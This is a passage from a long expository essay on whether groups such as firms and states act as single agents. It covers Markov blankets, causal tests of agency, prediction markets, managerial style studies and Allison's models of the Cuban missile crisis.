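The philosopher Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues object that this confuses a boundary in a model with a boundary in the world. Markov blankets began as a statistical tool for working out which variables in a model can be ignored. Where the blankets fall depends on which variables the modeller includes. If a model of our company leaves out the sales director's lunches with her largest customer, the order books may separate the company from its market. If the model includes the lunches, information gets in by another route and the boundary has to move, even though the company itself hasn't changed.

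Blankets are also far too common to identify agents. In a model of the company with forty branches, the forecast is a blanket between the branches and the factory, because the factory depends on the branches' orders only through the forecast. This doesn't make the factory an agent. Friston's defenders can reply that a useful model must pick up something real, and that some boundaries appear in many different models. That reply seems fair for cells, whose membranes a biologist can find without statistics, but it is less convincing for a company with agency staff, franchises and a parent company in another country.

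Some critics look for boundaries that a system makes for itself. In *Is Collective Agency a Coherent Idea?*, Stapleton and Froese (2015) take the enactive approach, which starts the study of minds from living bodies. A bacterium's chemistry builds the membrane that keeps the chemistry going, so the bacterium creates its own boundary, which doesn't depend on an observer. In their view, an agent must create its own boundary in a similar way, produce changes in its relation to its environment more than it undergoes them, and act on needs that arise from keeping itself in existence. They doubt that a simple flock of birds meets the last condition. The flock exists only as long as the birds follow the flocking rules, so it has no way of adjusting itself to stay in existence. Insect colonies seem to them much better candidates.

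A company sets a boundary of sorts by deciding whom to hire, whom to dismiss and whose signature binds it. That boundary can determine who a forecast belongs to. Suppose the three analysts work for an outside consultancy, which pools their evidence and sends the company a single figure of 96%. The factory follows the figure, and changing it would change what the factory does. No member of the company has made a forecast for it to copy, but the company has only bought a prediction, as a farmer does when he buys a newspaper for the weather. The fourth test should therefore exclude copies of an outsider's forecast as well as a member's, and we can apply it only after deciding, on non-statistical grounds, who is an outsider.

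## How can one test whether a group behaves as a single agent?

One way to test whether the people in a company behave as a single agent is to change what the company's actions lead to and see whether it then acts differently. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose in *Discovering Agents* that an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A firm that sets its price to make a profit would set a different one if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

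### Changing what actions lead to

Their simplest example is a mouse on the middle square of three, with ice on the floor. The mouse has a 75% chance of moving the way it aims and a 25% chance of sliding the other way. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and on the left otherwise. If the mouse aims right, its chance of finding the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70%. If it aims left, the chance is 30%.

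If an experimenter starts putting the cheese mostly on the left, and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this, a mouse that is after cheese will start aiming left. Moving the cheese secretly on a single trial would not test this, because the mouse couldn't know about it. The experimenter can also test whether the mouse cares about its position only as a means to cheese, by making its position irrelevant to whether it gets cheese and seeing whether it stops responding to changes in the ice. Kenton and colleagues turn such experiments into an algorithm for working out which variables in a system are decisions and which are the goals behind them. They prove that the algorithm works if, among other things, every agent makes the best choice available and can learn of each change.

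A thermostat fails this test. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still turn it on whenever the room is cold. But designers who had known about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it as together forming an agent.

The company with forty branches is in the same position. Suppose a new contract fines it heavily for low output. Under the board's ten-year-old rule, the factory would still cut output whenever the forecast dropped below the rule's threshold. If the board would notice the fines and rewrite the rule, the company, including its board, passes the test, but the factory and its rule alone do not. If nobody would ever rewrite the rule, the company's forecast guides its actions, but the company doesn't adapt as an agent would.

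### Players and their reasons

A company is harder to test than a mouse, because its members are agents too. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) provides a way to describe systems with several agents. An ordinary causal model specifies how variables affect one another and what would happen if someone changed one of them. A causal game adds decisions, whose rules the players choose, and utilities, which measure how well each player does. A mechanised game also treats the rules as variables, so one can ask how one player's rule would change if another player's rule, or the odds of some outcome, were different.

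In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) use this machinery to study when several players count as a single agent. They define an agent using a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome, and a rationality relation, which lists the policies that a player with this utility might adopt in each set of circumstances. The usual rationality relation is best response, which lists the policies that give the highest expected utility while everyone else's policies stay fixed. A decision-maker is an agent, relative to a utility function and a rationality relation, if its actual policy is on the list in all circumstances.

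This definition is too broad because it counts everything as an agent. Suppose the rock's utility is zero whatever happens. Every policy is then equally good, so lying still is always a best response, and the rock qualifies as an agent. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that describing something as an agent with a constant utility never leads to a false prediction, but only because it leads to no real predictions. They therefore call an agent non-trivial only if there are at least two sets of circumstances in which it would respond differently to the same observations. The rock fails this condition, and so does a factory whose rule nobody would ever change.

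The condition is still too broad. A door might stick more often after someone changes the heating schedule. In a model that leaves out humidity, the door would respond differently to the same push, so with a constant utility it would count as a non-trivial agent. Kenton and colleagues' method excludes the door because it requires the response to disappear once the behaviour has no further effects. The door would still stick if nobody needed to get through it, whereas the mouse would have no reason to change direction if going left or right made no difference to anything.

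### Translating from members to the group

Jørgensen and colleagues use causal abstraction to move from the members to the group. In causal abstraction, a simple causal model predicts the same effects of interventions as a more detailed one. For the company with forty branches, the detailed model contains each branch's orders, and the simple one contains only their total. Adding 50 units to one branch's orders corresponds to adding 50 to the total, and both models predict the same output. If the factory manager watches only her largest branch, the simple model fails, because the effect of adding 50 to the total depends on which branch placed the orders.

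In a mechanised abstraction, the members may also change their policies in response to an intervention. A researcher who claims that a group is one agent has to supply three things:

- An alignment, which assigns to each group-level variable the member-level variables that make it up, without using any of them twice.
- A value mapping, which translates what the members do into what the group does. For example, if six branches close, the company has left the region.
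- An intervention mapping, which translates changes in the members' rules or circumstances into changes at the group level.

The researcher can then predict the result of an intervention in two ways. She can intervene on the members, let them all adjust, and translate what they do into group-level terms. Or she can translate the intervention first and work out how the group would respond if it were a single agent. If both methods give the same probabilities for every intervention she can translate, the group-level model is a mechanised abstraction. The abstraction is strong if every possible group-level intervention also corresponds to an intervention on the members.

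Jørgensen and colleagues describe this as a behavioural approach. It resembles the intentional stance, but predictions of the group's behaviour must hold both under normal conditions and after someone interferes with the members.

### An actor and a critic

Kenton and colleagues' main worked example comes from machine learning. Actor-critic algorithms have two parts, a critic that rates the available actions and an actor that picks one. In the version they analysed, neither part has reward as its goal. The actor's utility is the critic's rating of the action it picks. The critic's utility depends only on accuracy and falls with the square of the gap between its rating and the actual reward, so it gains as much from rating a worthless action accurately as from rating a good one accurately.

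Suppose that two actions lead to state 1 with different probabilities, and otherwise to state 0. In one environment the chance of a reward is 90% in state 1 and 10% in state 0, and in the other these are reversed. An accurate critic gives the following ratings:

| | Action 0 | Action 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of reaching state 1 | 20% | 70% |
| Rating if state 1 is the good state | 0.26 | 0.66 |
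| Rating if state 0 is the good state | 0.74 | 0.34 |

The actor picks action 1 in one environment and action 0 in the other, the same choices a single agent would make if it wanted the reward. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this holds for any probabilities. Their group-level model leaves out the critic and contains one agent whose utility is the reward. This model is a strong mechanised abstraction of the actor and critic. Kenton and colleagues had already suggested it as an accurate but less detailed description, but they did not derive it from the two-agent model.

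The difference matters when working out what the system is trying to influence. An existing method for reading incentives off a diagram of a single agent suggests that neither part has any incentive to influence the state. But the pair does steer toward the good state, and the one-agent model explains why.

The proof relies on the critic rating both actions correctly, which its utility doesn't guarantee. Suppose the critic wrongly rates action 1 at zero in the first environment. The actor then takes action 0, which the critic accurately rates at 0.26, so the critic loses nothing by its mistake about action 1. Each part is doing as well as it can given what the other is doing, but together they collect far less reward than they could. The group-level model also can't represent an intervention on the critic, so it can't be used to predict what would happen if someone tampered with the ratings.

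### Members who share a goal

Unlike an actor and a critic, two members may share a goal, but they can still fail to behave as a single agent. Suppose two departments that care only about the company's gain must each choose between old and new software. The company gains 1 if both use the old software, 2 if both use the new, and nothing if they differ. If both have the old software, neither can improve matters by switching alone. The departments may therefore settle on either the old software or the new, whereas a single agent making both choices would always pick the new.

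Jørgensen and colleagues use a case with these payoffs to show that a shared utility isn't enough. The member-level model has two stable outcomes but the group-level model has only one, so the group-level model is not an abstraction of the member-level model. The result changes if each department chooses what would be best once the other had adapted to it, which Jørgensen and colleagues call first-mover rationality. Each department then switches, expecting the other to follow, and the pair behaves as one agent. So whether colleagues with a common purpose form one agent can depend on how they reason about one another.

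Kenton and colleagues' algorithm can't distinguish a single agent from several agents that share a goal. When they applied it to a human and a robot assistant with the same utility, it returned a single agent, which they regard as a mistake. They had assumed that separate agents have separate goals, and they leave the case of shared goals to later work.

### Members who never adapt

Jørgensen and colleagues also want to be able to rule out agency at the group level. Their Proposition 16 does so under three conditions:

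1. The group-level model is a strong mechanised abstraction of the member-level one.
2. The members whose behaviour makes up the group's decision follow fixed policies, whatever happens to the rest of the system.
3. The group-level description doesn't merge different situations that the members' decisions might depend on.

In that case, the group's decision can't be that of a non-trivial agent. By the first condition, one can produce any two sets of group-level circumstances by intervening on the members' surroundings. The members follow the same policies under both sets, so they respond to any given situation in the same way. Since the group-level description distinguishes those situations, the group also responds to each of them in the same way. But a non-trivial agent would have to respond differently in at least one case.

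The third condition rules out a false appearance of adaptation. For example, the staff of a shop might always close early when it snows and stay open when it rains. If rain is more common than snow, a researcher who records both as "bad weather" will find that the shop usually stays open in bad weather. If colder winters then make snow more common than rain, she will find that it usually closes early, and may conclude that the shop has changed its policy, even though the staff are following the same rule as before.

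The proposition applies to few human groups, because people do revise their habits when the consequences change. It does apply to a company's automatic procedures, if one excludes the people who could rewrite them. It doesn't establish that a group whose members adapt will be an agent, as the two departments show. Jørgensen and colleagues present the proposition as a first example of a theory of when group-level agency can and can't arise.

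### Five countries and their emissions

Most groups fall between these extremes, so Jørgensen and colleagues also measure how closely a one-agent model fits. They simulate five countries, with 1,000 citizens in total, that each vote on how much pollution to emit. Every citizen gains from her own country's emissions, up to a point, and loses from the total emissions of all five. They then make some citizens less keen on pollution, as a tax or a campaign might. If a country behaves as an agent, one could predict its reaction without working out what every citizen would do.

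At the group level, each country c has a utility of the same form as a citizen's:

A × q − B × q² − D × Q²

Here q is the country's own emissions and Q is the total. A, B and D are numbers that describe the country, for its appetite for polluting, how quickly the benefit runs out, and how much it minds the total. If every country makes its best response to the others, each one emits

q = ½ × (A/B) − (D/B) × Q

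and the total is half the sum of the countries' A/B, divided by one plus the sum of their D/B.

If two countries both have A/B = 10 and D/B = 0.5, their total emissions are 10/2 = 5, and each emits 5 − 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. If a campaign in the first country then lowers its A/B to 8, the total falls to 9/2 = 4.5. The first country emits 4 − 2.25 = 1.75, and the second emits 5 − 2.25 = 2.75. The second country pollutes more because the first pollutes less, even though nobody in the second has changed their preferences.

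To connect the two levels, Jørgensen and colleagues trained a neural network to turn the changes in citizens' preferences into a value of A/B for each country. They estimated D/B separately and assumed that the interventions left it alone. After training on 1,000 simulated interventions, they tested the predictions on 500 new ones, under three ways of voting:

- Vickrey-Clarke-Groves: citizens report their preferences, payments make it worth their while to be honest, and the country picks the level with the highest total utility for its citizens.
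- Median voting: the country adopts the median of its citizens' votes.
- Random dictator: the country does what one randomly chosen citizen wants.

The table gives the average error in predicted emissions, summed over the five countries. The baseline always predicts the emissions the countries would have had without intervention.

| | One-agent model | Baseline | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
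| Median voting | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

Under Vickrey-Clarke-Groves, the one-agent model is exact by construction, because the citizens' utilities add up to a formula of the same form as the country's. The remaining error comes from training the network. The result for median voting is more informative, because the one-agent model is not guaranteed to be exact there. Jørgensen and colleagues take this result as a sign that one can usefully treat countries that vote this way as agents.

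That conclusion is stronger than the evidence, because the network can assign every country a new A/B after every intervention. Suppose that in the example with two countries, the second one doesn't react and stays at 2.5. Then the prediction of 2.75 was wrong. But if we now say that the first country's A/B was really 7.75 and the second's had dropped to 9.25, the equation gives exactly 1.75 and 2.5. We can find values that fit any definite set of emissions in this way, however the countries arrived at them. The network receives the changes to all 1,000 citizens at once, so it can lower the second country's appetite for pollution because of a campaign in the first.

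Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, found the same problem in research on the inner workings of neural networks, where causal abstraction is a popular tool. They proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, any neural network can be mapped to any algorithm if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated. In one experiment, they perfectly matched a language model with random weights to an algorithm for a language task. They conclude that causal abstraction is uninformative without some assumption about how a system encodes information. Jørgensen and colleagues similarly say that any further restrictions on the mapping have to come from the context.

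For countries, a natural restriction would be to let each country's A/B depend only on its own citizens. The second country's rise to 2.75 would then be a prediction that could fail. Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting would still meet this restriction, because under it A/B is the citizens' combined appetite for pollution divided by their combined B. It would also be useful to compare the results with those of a network that predicts emissions directly from the citizens' preferences, without treating countries as agents. If that network did equally well, the low error would be due to the network and not to treating countries as agents. The baseline can't settle this because it ignores the intervention.

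The random dictator's failure is also ambiguous. The mapping gives each country a single A/B regardless of which citizen is drawn as dictator, so the model can't account for the draw. If the same citizen decided every time, the one-agent model would fit perfectly, because her own utility has the form that the equation requires. A company that always follows its head of planning would also do very well on this test. Median voting may fit well for a similar reason, since each country then adopts roughly what some citizen in the middle prefers. The test can show that a group behaves like one agent, but not that the agent is more than one of the group's members.

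None of these countries needs a model of the future, either. The simulation has no passage of time, only a set of emissions levels at which every country is making its best response to the others. Jørgensen and colleagues note that their models describe such equilibria however the players reached them, and aren't suited to studying how players learn. A group could reach the same equilibrium without forecasting anything. The researchers call the simulation a proof of concept. They chose simplicity over realism and didn't use any real country's decisions.

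### The choice of frame

All these tests require someone to choose which variables to include, and that choice can affect the answer. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that if a model of the mouse left out the cheese, their method would identify the mouse's position as its goal. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) raise a related objection in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. Kenton and colleagues' algorithm finds an agent in a model of the mouse that includes the rules as variables, but not in essentially the same model without them. MacDermott and colleagues replace the yes-or-no verdict with a continuous measure, based on how well one can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a goal.

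Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that no definition can avoid such choices. They take an agent to be something that has a boundary, originates its own actions, has a goal and adapts its behaviour to what happens. They claim that whether something meets each requirement depends on the observer's prior commitments, which they call a reference frame. The boundary of a person holding a stick might be her hand or the tip of the stick, depending on what she is using it for. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° could be described as having that as its goal. Someone who always does the same thing in the same situation is adaptive if any change in output counts as adapting, but not if only a change in policy counts.

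If Abel and colleagues are right, a sceptic can't reject group agents merely because an observer has to decide where a company ends, since the same is true of a person with a stick. But their view also implies that finding one frame in which a group is an agent proves little. The speed of a car depends on a reference frame too, but physicists can agree about it because they have exact rules for converting between frames. Abel and colleagues have no such rules yet. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal definition of frames and a proof of their main claim to later work.

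But once the observer has fixed the variables and said how interventions on the members translate to the group, an experiment can still prove her wrong. This would happen if she treated the two departments as one agent and they stuck with the old software. Abel and colleagues suggest that one might choose between frames by how well they predict or explain. In the simulation of the five countries, Jørgensen and colleagues computed the true emissions from the citizens' preferences, so a group-level frame could offer at most a good prediction with less computation.

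## Do firms plan and act as wholes?

Philosophers cite firms more often than any other kind of group agent. Firms also leave records, so researchers can look up what a company forecast, who was running it at the time, and what it did next.

### Official decisions

In 1979 French argued that a corporation can have intentions because it has an internal decision structure. This structure consists of an organisation chart, which sets out who may decide what, and rules for recognising a decision as the corporation's own. In his example, three Gulf Oil executives vote on whether the company should join a uranium cartel. If they vote to join by the prescribed procedure and joining fits the company's established policy, he argues, Gulf Oil joins for a reason of its own, whatever the executives' private motives.

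The philosopher John Danley replied that only persons can intend anything, and that official charts don't reflect how companies actually decide. If the chief executive settled the matter over lunch, the vote still counts as Gulf Oil's decision under French's rules, but it may have made no difference to what happened. Patricia Werhane objected that an imaginary company run entirely by robots and computers, which she called Robotron, would have a decision structure of French's kind but still not be a moral person. Her objection bears more on whether corporations can be blamed than on whether they are agents, because Pettit's bottle-righting robot is an agent even though nobody blames it for its mistakes.

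### A forecast on its way to the factory

We can follow one forecast through an invented office-chair company to see whether its official structure produces a single plan. Each of the four regional sales managers expects to sell 1,000 chairs next quarter. Their bonuses depend on beating their own estimates, so each reports 900. The finance director adds these up to 3,600, knows from experience that sales managers hold back a tenth, and corrects the total to 4,000. The board approves a budget of 4,400 to give the staff something to aim for. The personnel department has a standing rule to employ one assembler for every 100 chairs in the budget. The company has 40 assemblers, so the department recruits four more. The factory manager, who was left with a warehouse full of unsold chairs last year, orders parts for only 3,800.

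This company hired four people because of the board's figure of 4,400 chair sales, though nobody there expects to sell that many. The order for parts depends instead on how many sales the factory manager expects, so either decision could change without the other. The company therefore acts on two models of the future at once, and it now employs people to assemble chairs for which it has bought no parts.

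This company bases its hiring on the finance director's forecast plus a tenth, so it resembles the company that follows its head of planning. If a spreadsheet added the tenth and nobody looked at the total, the corrected forecast would pass the four tests for a group's own model of the future.

The chair company is typical of firms as Richard Cyert and James March described them in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). They saw a firm as a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders and others who bargain over its goals. The bargaining rarely settles their conflicts for good. Each department deals with its own part of the problem, managers attend to different goals at different times, and spare cash and stock absorb the inconsistencies. Estimates also depend on what people think the estimates are for. In an experiment by Cyert, March and William Starbuck, people made estimates from the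 same figures, which were sometimes labelled as costs and sometimes as sales. They tended to estimate high for costs and low for sales.

Cyert and March also thought that managers avoid having to predict the distant future by reacting to the latest problem and by using long contracts and industry customs to make their surroundings more predictable. If this is right, a company may need much less of a model of the future than its planning documents suggest.

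### Habits and contracts

Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter, in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), located a firm's knowledge in its routines, the regular ways its staff do things. An organisation retains this knowledge largely by using it. In the chair company, a buyer knows which supplier to ring when the foam runs low, and the supplier's clerk knows what she means by "the usual". Neither could write down the whole procedure. Newcomers learn their part from the people around them, so a routine can survive long after everyone who started it has left. It might not survive if half the staff left in the same week, or if the factory stood idle for five years.

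This supports the claim that the pattern survives a change of members, but it gives little support to the claim about foresight. The buyer's phone call links a cue to a response, as the council contractor's rule about salt lorries does.

In 1976 Michael Jensen and William Meckling described the firm as a legal fiction that links contracts among owners, managers, workers, lenders, suppliers and customers, rather than as an individual. On their view, a firm's behaviour, like a market's, results from bargaining among people with conflicting aims. They thought asking what a firm wants was as misleading as asking what the wheat market wants.

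The comparison is a useful reply to anyone who assumes that a company must have a single purpose. But unlike the price of wheat, the chair company's budget included an instruction to the personnel department to hire four assemblers. Jensen and Meckling could say that the department obeys because its staff are paid under contract to do so. That explains why they follow the budget, but to explain why the figure in it was 4,400, we have to look at the board and its procedures.

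### Firms that only look foresighted

The economist Armen Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, explained how a firm could do well for decades, and always seem ready for the next change in its market, without any foresight. He imagines thousands of travellers setting out from Chicago, each on a road chosen at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so before long only the travellers on that road are still driving, and an observer might well call them wise. If someone moves the petrol to another road, different travellers will get through, although nobody has changed direction.

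A company's long record of success is weaker evidence of foresight than it looks. Alchian borrows a calculation from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when both players have won the same number of tosses. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. So before we credit a century-old company with foresight, we need to know how many companies started at the same time.

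Selection can even make an industry respond sensibly to a change when no firm in it does. Suppose wages rise and no employer adjusts his workforce. Firms that happen to use less labour and more machinery now have lower costs than the others and are more likely to survive, so the average firm will use less labour than before. An economist could predict this without knowing what anyone in the industry believes. Employers may also copy whatever seems to have worked for others. Alchian thought that many customary rules, such as a standard mark-up on cost, began this way.

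He didn't claim that firms never plan. He began with pure chance to see how much it could explain, then added imitation and trial and error. According to *One analogy can hide another* (2009), evolutionary economists regard his article as the revival of their approach, while mainstream economists value it as a defence of the assumption that firms maximise profit.

Alchian's argument means that to test for foresight, researchers have to follow the same firm through a change. The average firm can change just because some firms close, even if nobody looked ahead. But if a firm changes its plans after hearing of a new tax and before the tax has cost it anything, selection among firms can't explain the timing, though an old rule for dealing with taxes might.

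### Betting inside the company

*Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013) studied three companies whose employees bet on the company's future. In a simple market, a contract pays 1 if a project finishes on time and nothing if it doesn't. An employee who thinks the chance is 70% will buy at a price of 0.60, and her purchase tends to push the price up. The price therefore combines what many people know, and can serve as a forecast even though no individual employee made it.

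Google opened its prediction markets to all employees, and 1,465 of them traded between 2005 and 2007. At Ford, 902 employees from relevant departments bet on weekly car sales and on new features. Koch Industries, which makes basic materials, invited 58 employees to bet mainly on economic and political events. The rewards were small, with Google spending $10,000 a quarter on prizes and Koch offering only recognition.

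Ford provides the clearest comparison because it employed experts to make official sales forecasts. Cowgill and Zitzewitz compared these with the market's forecasts made at the same time, for six models over 13 weeks. The market's mean squared error was about 26% lower, so its typical error was about 14% smaller. With only 78 forecasts, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in ten. At Google and Koch, no one made official forecasts of the same things, so Cowgill and Zitzewitz compared the markets with the ranges and thresholds that knowledgeable employees had chosen when setting up the bets. The markets' squared errors were 27% lower at Google and 8% to 9% lower at Koch. The statistical evidence for these differences is much stronger, but the employees probably took less care than Ford's experts did.

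At Google, traders overpriced contracts on good news, especially contracts on finishing projects on time, which were about 24 percentage points too high after allowing for other biases. People working on a project, and their friends, tended to bet on its success, while programmers and staff at headquarters tended to bet the other way and made money. New employees were particularly optimistic, and Cowgill and Zitzewitz suggest that they may have mistaken targets for forecasts. Google advised its staff to set goals that they would meet about 65% of the time, so anyone who read the official goals as predictions would often have been disappointed. A new recruit who read the chair company's budget as a forecast would make the same mistake.

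Employees also share information and mistakes. *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008) found strong correlations in trading among Google employees who sat within a few feet of one another. A hundred traders in one building may therefore provide much less evidence than a hundred independent traders, like the three analysts who all read the same newsletter.

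These markets show that a company can produce an informative forecast that isn't a copy of any member's. It is less clear that the forecasts guided the companies. Most of the traders at Ford never saw the official sales forecasts, which the company guarded closely and took seriously. When Cowgill and Zitzewitz used both forecasts to predict sales, the market's received a weight of 0.67 and the expert's 0.38, so the two probably contained different information. Ford's best available forecast would have combined them, but its plans for parts and production presumably followed the expert's alone. If so, the market's forecast, which has the better claim to be the group's own, did not affect production.

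There were exceptions. Ford announced in 2011 that it had dropped a branded bicycle carrier and an in-car vacuum cleaner because of trading in its market on new features. At Google, managers had failed for six straight quarters to hire an executive for a new project, and traders gave them poor odds. A senior executive told a company meeting that management had responded to the odds by looking into the problem, and managers filled the post that quarter. Cowgill and Zitzewitz hoped to test such effects by choosing at random which goals would have a market, but Google had too few goals for the experiment to detect any plausible effect. They also know of four companies whose senior managers closed or restricted a market after it forecast trouble with a project. Asterisk's *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google* describes the record of corporate markets as mixed.

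Surveys of ordinary business forecasts give a better idea of whether firms act on what they expect. Mari Tanaka, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that Japanese firms that forecast faster national growth hired and invested more the following year. Firms whose forecasts were too high or too low tended to have lower profits. In a survey of American managers, the economist Jose Maria Barrero found that they were not too optimistic on average about their own firms' sales growth. But they were too sure of their forecasts, and they expected recent good or bad luck to last longer than it did.

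Given these surveys and the markets, it is reasonable to say that many firms have fairly good models of the future. The surveys don't show whose models these are, because one person usually fills in the questionnaire, and her answer may come from a planning file, a committee or her own judgment.

### When managers move

*Managing with Style* (Bertrand and Schoar, 2003) examines what happens to firms' policies when top managers change jobs. If a firm's policies stayed the same whoever ran it, that would support the claim that the pattern doesn't depend on particular members, whereas policies that followed managers to their next firm would count against the claim.

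They used records of large American companies from 1969 to 1999 to identify slightly over 500 managers who had spent at least three years in each of two or more firms. The sample covered about 600 firms. For each policy, such as how much to borrow, they first accounted for the firm's usual level, the year, and changing circumstances such as the firm's size. They then measured how much of the remaining variation was associated with the identity of the managers.

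For example, suppose one firm's debts are usually 30% of its assets and another's are 40%. Under a certain finance chief, the first firm's debts rise to 36%, after adjusting for its circumstances. When she moves to the second firm, its debts rise to 43%. She brought six extra points to the first firm and three to the second. Bertrand and Schoar found about this much persistence in debt on average, with one extra point in a manager's first job followed by about half a point in her second.

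The next table gives the extra share of variation, in percentage points, that their statistical models could account for once they included the managers.

| Policy | Added by including managers |
|---|---|
| Acquisitions | 11 |
| Diversification | 11 |
| Interest coverage (earnings relative to interest payments) | 10 |
| Dividends | 7 |
| Capital spending | just over 5 |
| Cash holdings | 3 |
| Debt | 2 |

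Differences between managers could still be large. The firms in the sample averaged about 0.7 acquisitions a year. A manager at the 75th percentile added 0.44 to that, and one at the 25th percentile subtracted 0.49.

However, the firm and its circumstances accounted for 91% of the variation in capital spending before Bertrand and Schoar took account of who was in charge. That figure includes the effects of everything that stays constant about a firm, such as its industry and the sort of buildings it needs, so it is weaker support for the virtual machine than it seems. It may also include the effects of people. If a founder has run a company for thirty years and never worked elsewhere, the method attributes all his habits to the company.

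The results also don't show that managers caused the policies associated with them. A board that wants to buy other companies may hire someone known for buying companies. Bertrand and Schoar say that firms don't choose managers at random and that their estimates are not causal. To check whether the changes had begun before the new manager came, they treated each manager as having arrived three years early, and found almost no sign of the manager's style in those years. This rules out some coincidences, but a board may have decided on a new strategy and waited for the right person before starting it.

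Later studies give less support to the idea of personal style. In 2013 Fee, Hadlock and Pierce examined cases in which a chief executive had died, fallen ill or reached retirement age, so that the departure was not part of a change of strategy. Company policies varied no more after these departures than they normally do. They did change more when boards had forced the chief executive out. Fee and colleagues also randomly assigned managers to second employers in their data and found that the usual test still reported strong manager effects. This happens because company policies drift over time, so almost any run of years will differ from the firm's long-term average, whoever the managers are.

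Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon reached a different result in 2020 when they studied Danish chief executives who spent time in hospital. Profits and investment fell while the executives were away, and the absence of other senior managers had no similar effect. But a company can need somebody in a post without needing that particular person, just as a computer needs a processor but works as before with an equivalent one. The claim about changing members concerns replacement, which Fee and colleagues studied, while the hospital cases mostly concern absence.

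The evidence therefore supports a moderate version of the claim for large firms. Much of what these firms do continues when their top managers change, though acquisitions and diversification seem to depend more on who is in charge, or at least on whom the board chose and why. There is no reason to expect the same of a small company with one dominant owner.

### Explaining what a firm does

Whether it helps to treat a firm as an agent depends partly on what else could explain its behaviour. Cyert and March wrote down the rules of thumb that a department store used to set its prices, and the rules reproduced most of a sample of actual prices to the penny. Someone could use these rules without asking what the buyers thought about the future or treating the store as having beliefs and desires. The procedure explains the prices, as it also explained the behaviour of the board that voted on conditions.

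Describing the firm as an agent is more useful when its managers face a situation they have no rule for. If a new tariff doubles the price of steel, an analyst may predict that the chair company will switch to wooden frames because it wants to protect its profits and expects the tariff to last. That prediction can be wrong if the sales department earns its bonuses on steel chairs and blocks the change. In that case, Jensen and Meckling's description of the firm as a web of contracts would be more useful.

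The finance director's figure of 4,000 chairs, the board's 4,400 and the factory manager's 3,800 cause the same difficulty. An analyst who says that the chair company "expects to sell 4,400 chairs" will correctly predict that it recruits four assemblers but will be wrong about how many parts it buys. Her predictions would be more accurate for a company whose hiring, purchasing and borrowing all followed the same figure. She could test whether a company works this way by changing the figure and checking whether all three change with it.

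## Does treating states as agents explain what they do?

Newspapers describe states as wanting and expecting things even more freely than they do companies. On 22 October 1962, President Kennedy announced that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba and that the American navy would stop ships from bringing in more weapons. Six days later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles. A natural explanation of the blockade is that the United States wanted the missiles gone and expected an attack on them to start a war. In a 1969 article and his 1971 book *Essence of Decision*, the political scientist Graham Allison explained the crisis in this way, as the choice of a single rational actor, but also as the output of organisational routines and as the result of bargaining among officials.

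### One actor with a plan

An analyst who treats a state as a single rational actor looks for a goal that its action served better than the alternatives. Such an analyst would explain the American blockade of Cuba in 1962 by comparing it with the other options. If the United States had done nothing, nobody would have believed its next warning. A complaint to the United Nations would have given Soviet crews time to finish the missile sites. An invasion meant fighting Soviet troops, and an air strike would have killed Russians and might have missed some of the missiles. The blockade showed resolve but left the next move to Khrushchev, and it took place in waters where the American navy was far stronger.

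This account explains why the United States acted at all, and why it chose something between a protest and an attack. It also fits the fact that Kennedy didn't blockade Cuba over the anti-aircraft sites he had known since the end of August that the Soviets were building there.

The single-actor account doesn't explain why the Americans found the missiles in mid-October rather than September, or why they gave up the air strike that Kennedy and most of his advisers at first preferred. Allison also complains more generally that an imaginative analyst can find a rationale for almost anything a government does. Two experts on the Soviet Union inferred from the size of the deployment that Moscow wanted to catch up with the United States in nuclear weapons, since a few medium-range missiles would have been enough to defend Cuba. Historians who later used Soviet records, such as Aleksandr Fursenko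 and Timothy Naftali, found that Khrushchev also cared a good deal about protecting Cuba from invasion. The single-actor account would have worked equally well with either goal.

Historians have also corrected the story that this account was meant to explain. In Allison's version, the United States refuses to trade its missiles in Turkey for those in Cuba because a crisis was the wrong time for concessions. But on 27 October Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, privately assured the Soviet ambassador that the missiles in Turkey would be gone within months. A rational actor can make a secret deal, but the actor here was a handful of officials, and most of the American government believed there had been no trade.

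History News Network reports that Michael Dobbs, using naval intelligence logs, found that the Soviet ships had turned back the day before Secretary of State Dean Rusk remarked that the other side had "just blinked", and were nowhere near the American warships. Allison's book repeats the mistaken account that they stopped in front of the American ships. Khrushchev seems to have been responding to Kennedy's announcement and not to the sight of destroyers.

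### Routines

In Allison's second account, a government is a loose alliance of organisations, each with a limited set of procedures it can carry out. Leaders can choose among these procedures and start them, but they can't easily change them during a crisis.

Slow reporting and a dispute between organisations explain when the United States discovered the missiles in Cuba. An American agent there saw the rear of a missile on 12 September, but reports like his took nine to twelve days to reach Washington. On 4 October a committee ordered a spy plane to fly over western Cuba. The Air Force and the CIA then argued about whose pilot should fly it, because each was protecting its claim to future flights, and the plane that photographed the missiles didn't fly until 14 October. No goal of the United States required the ten-day delay.

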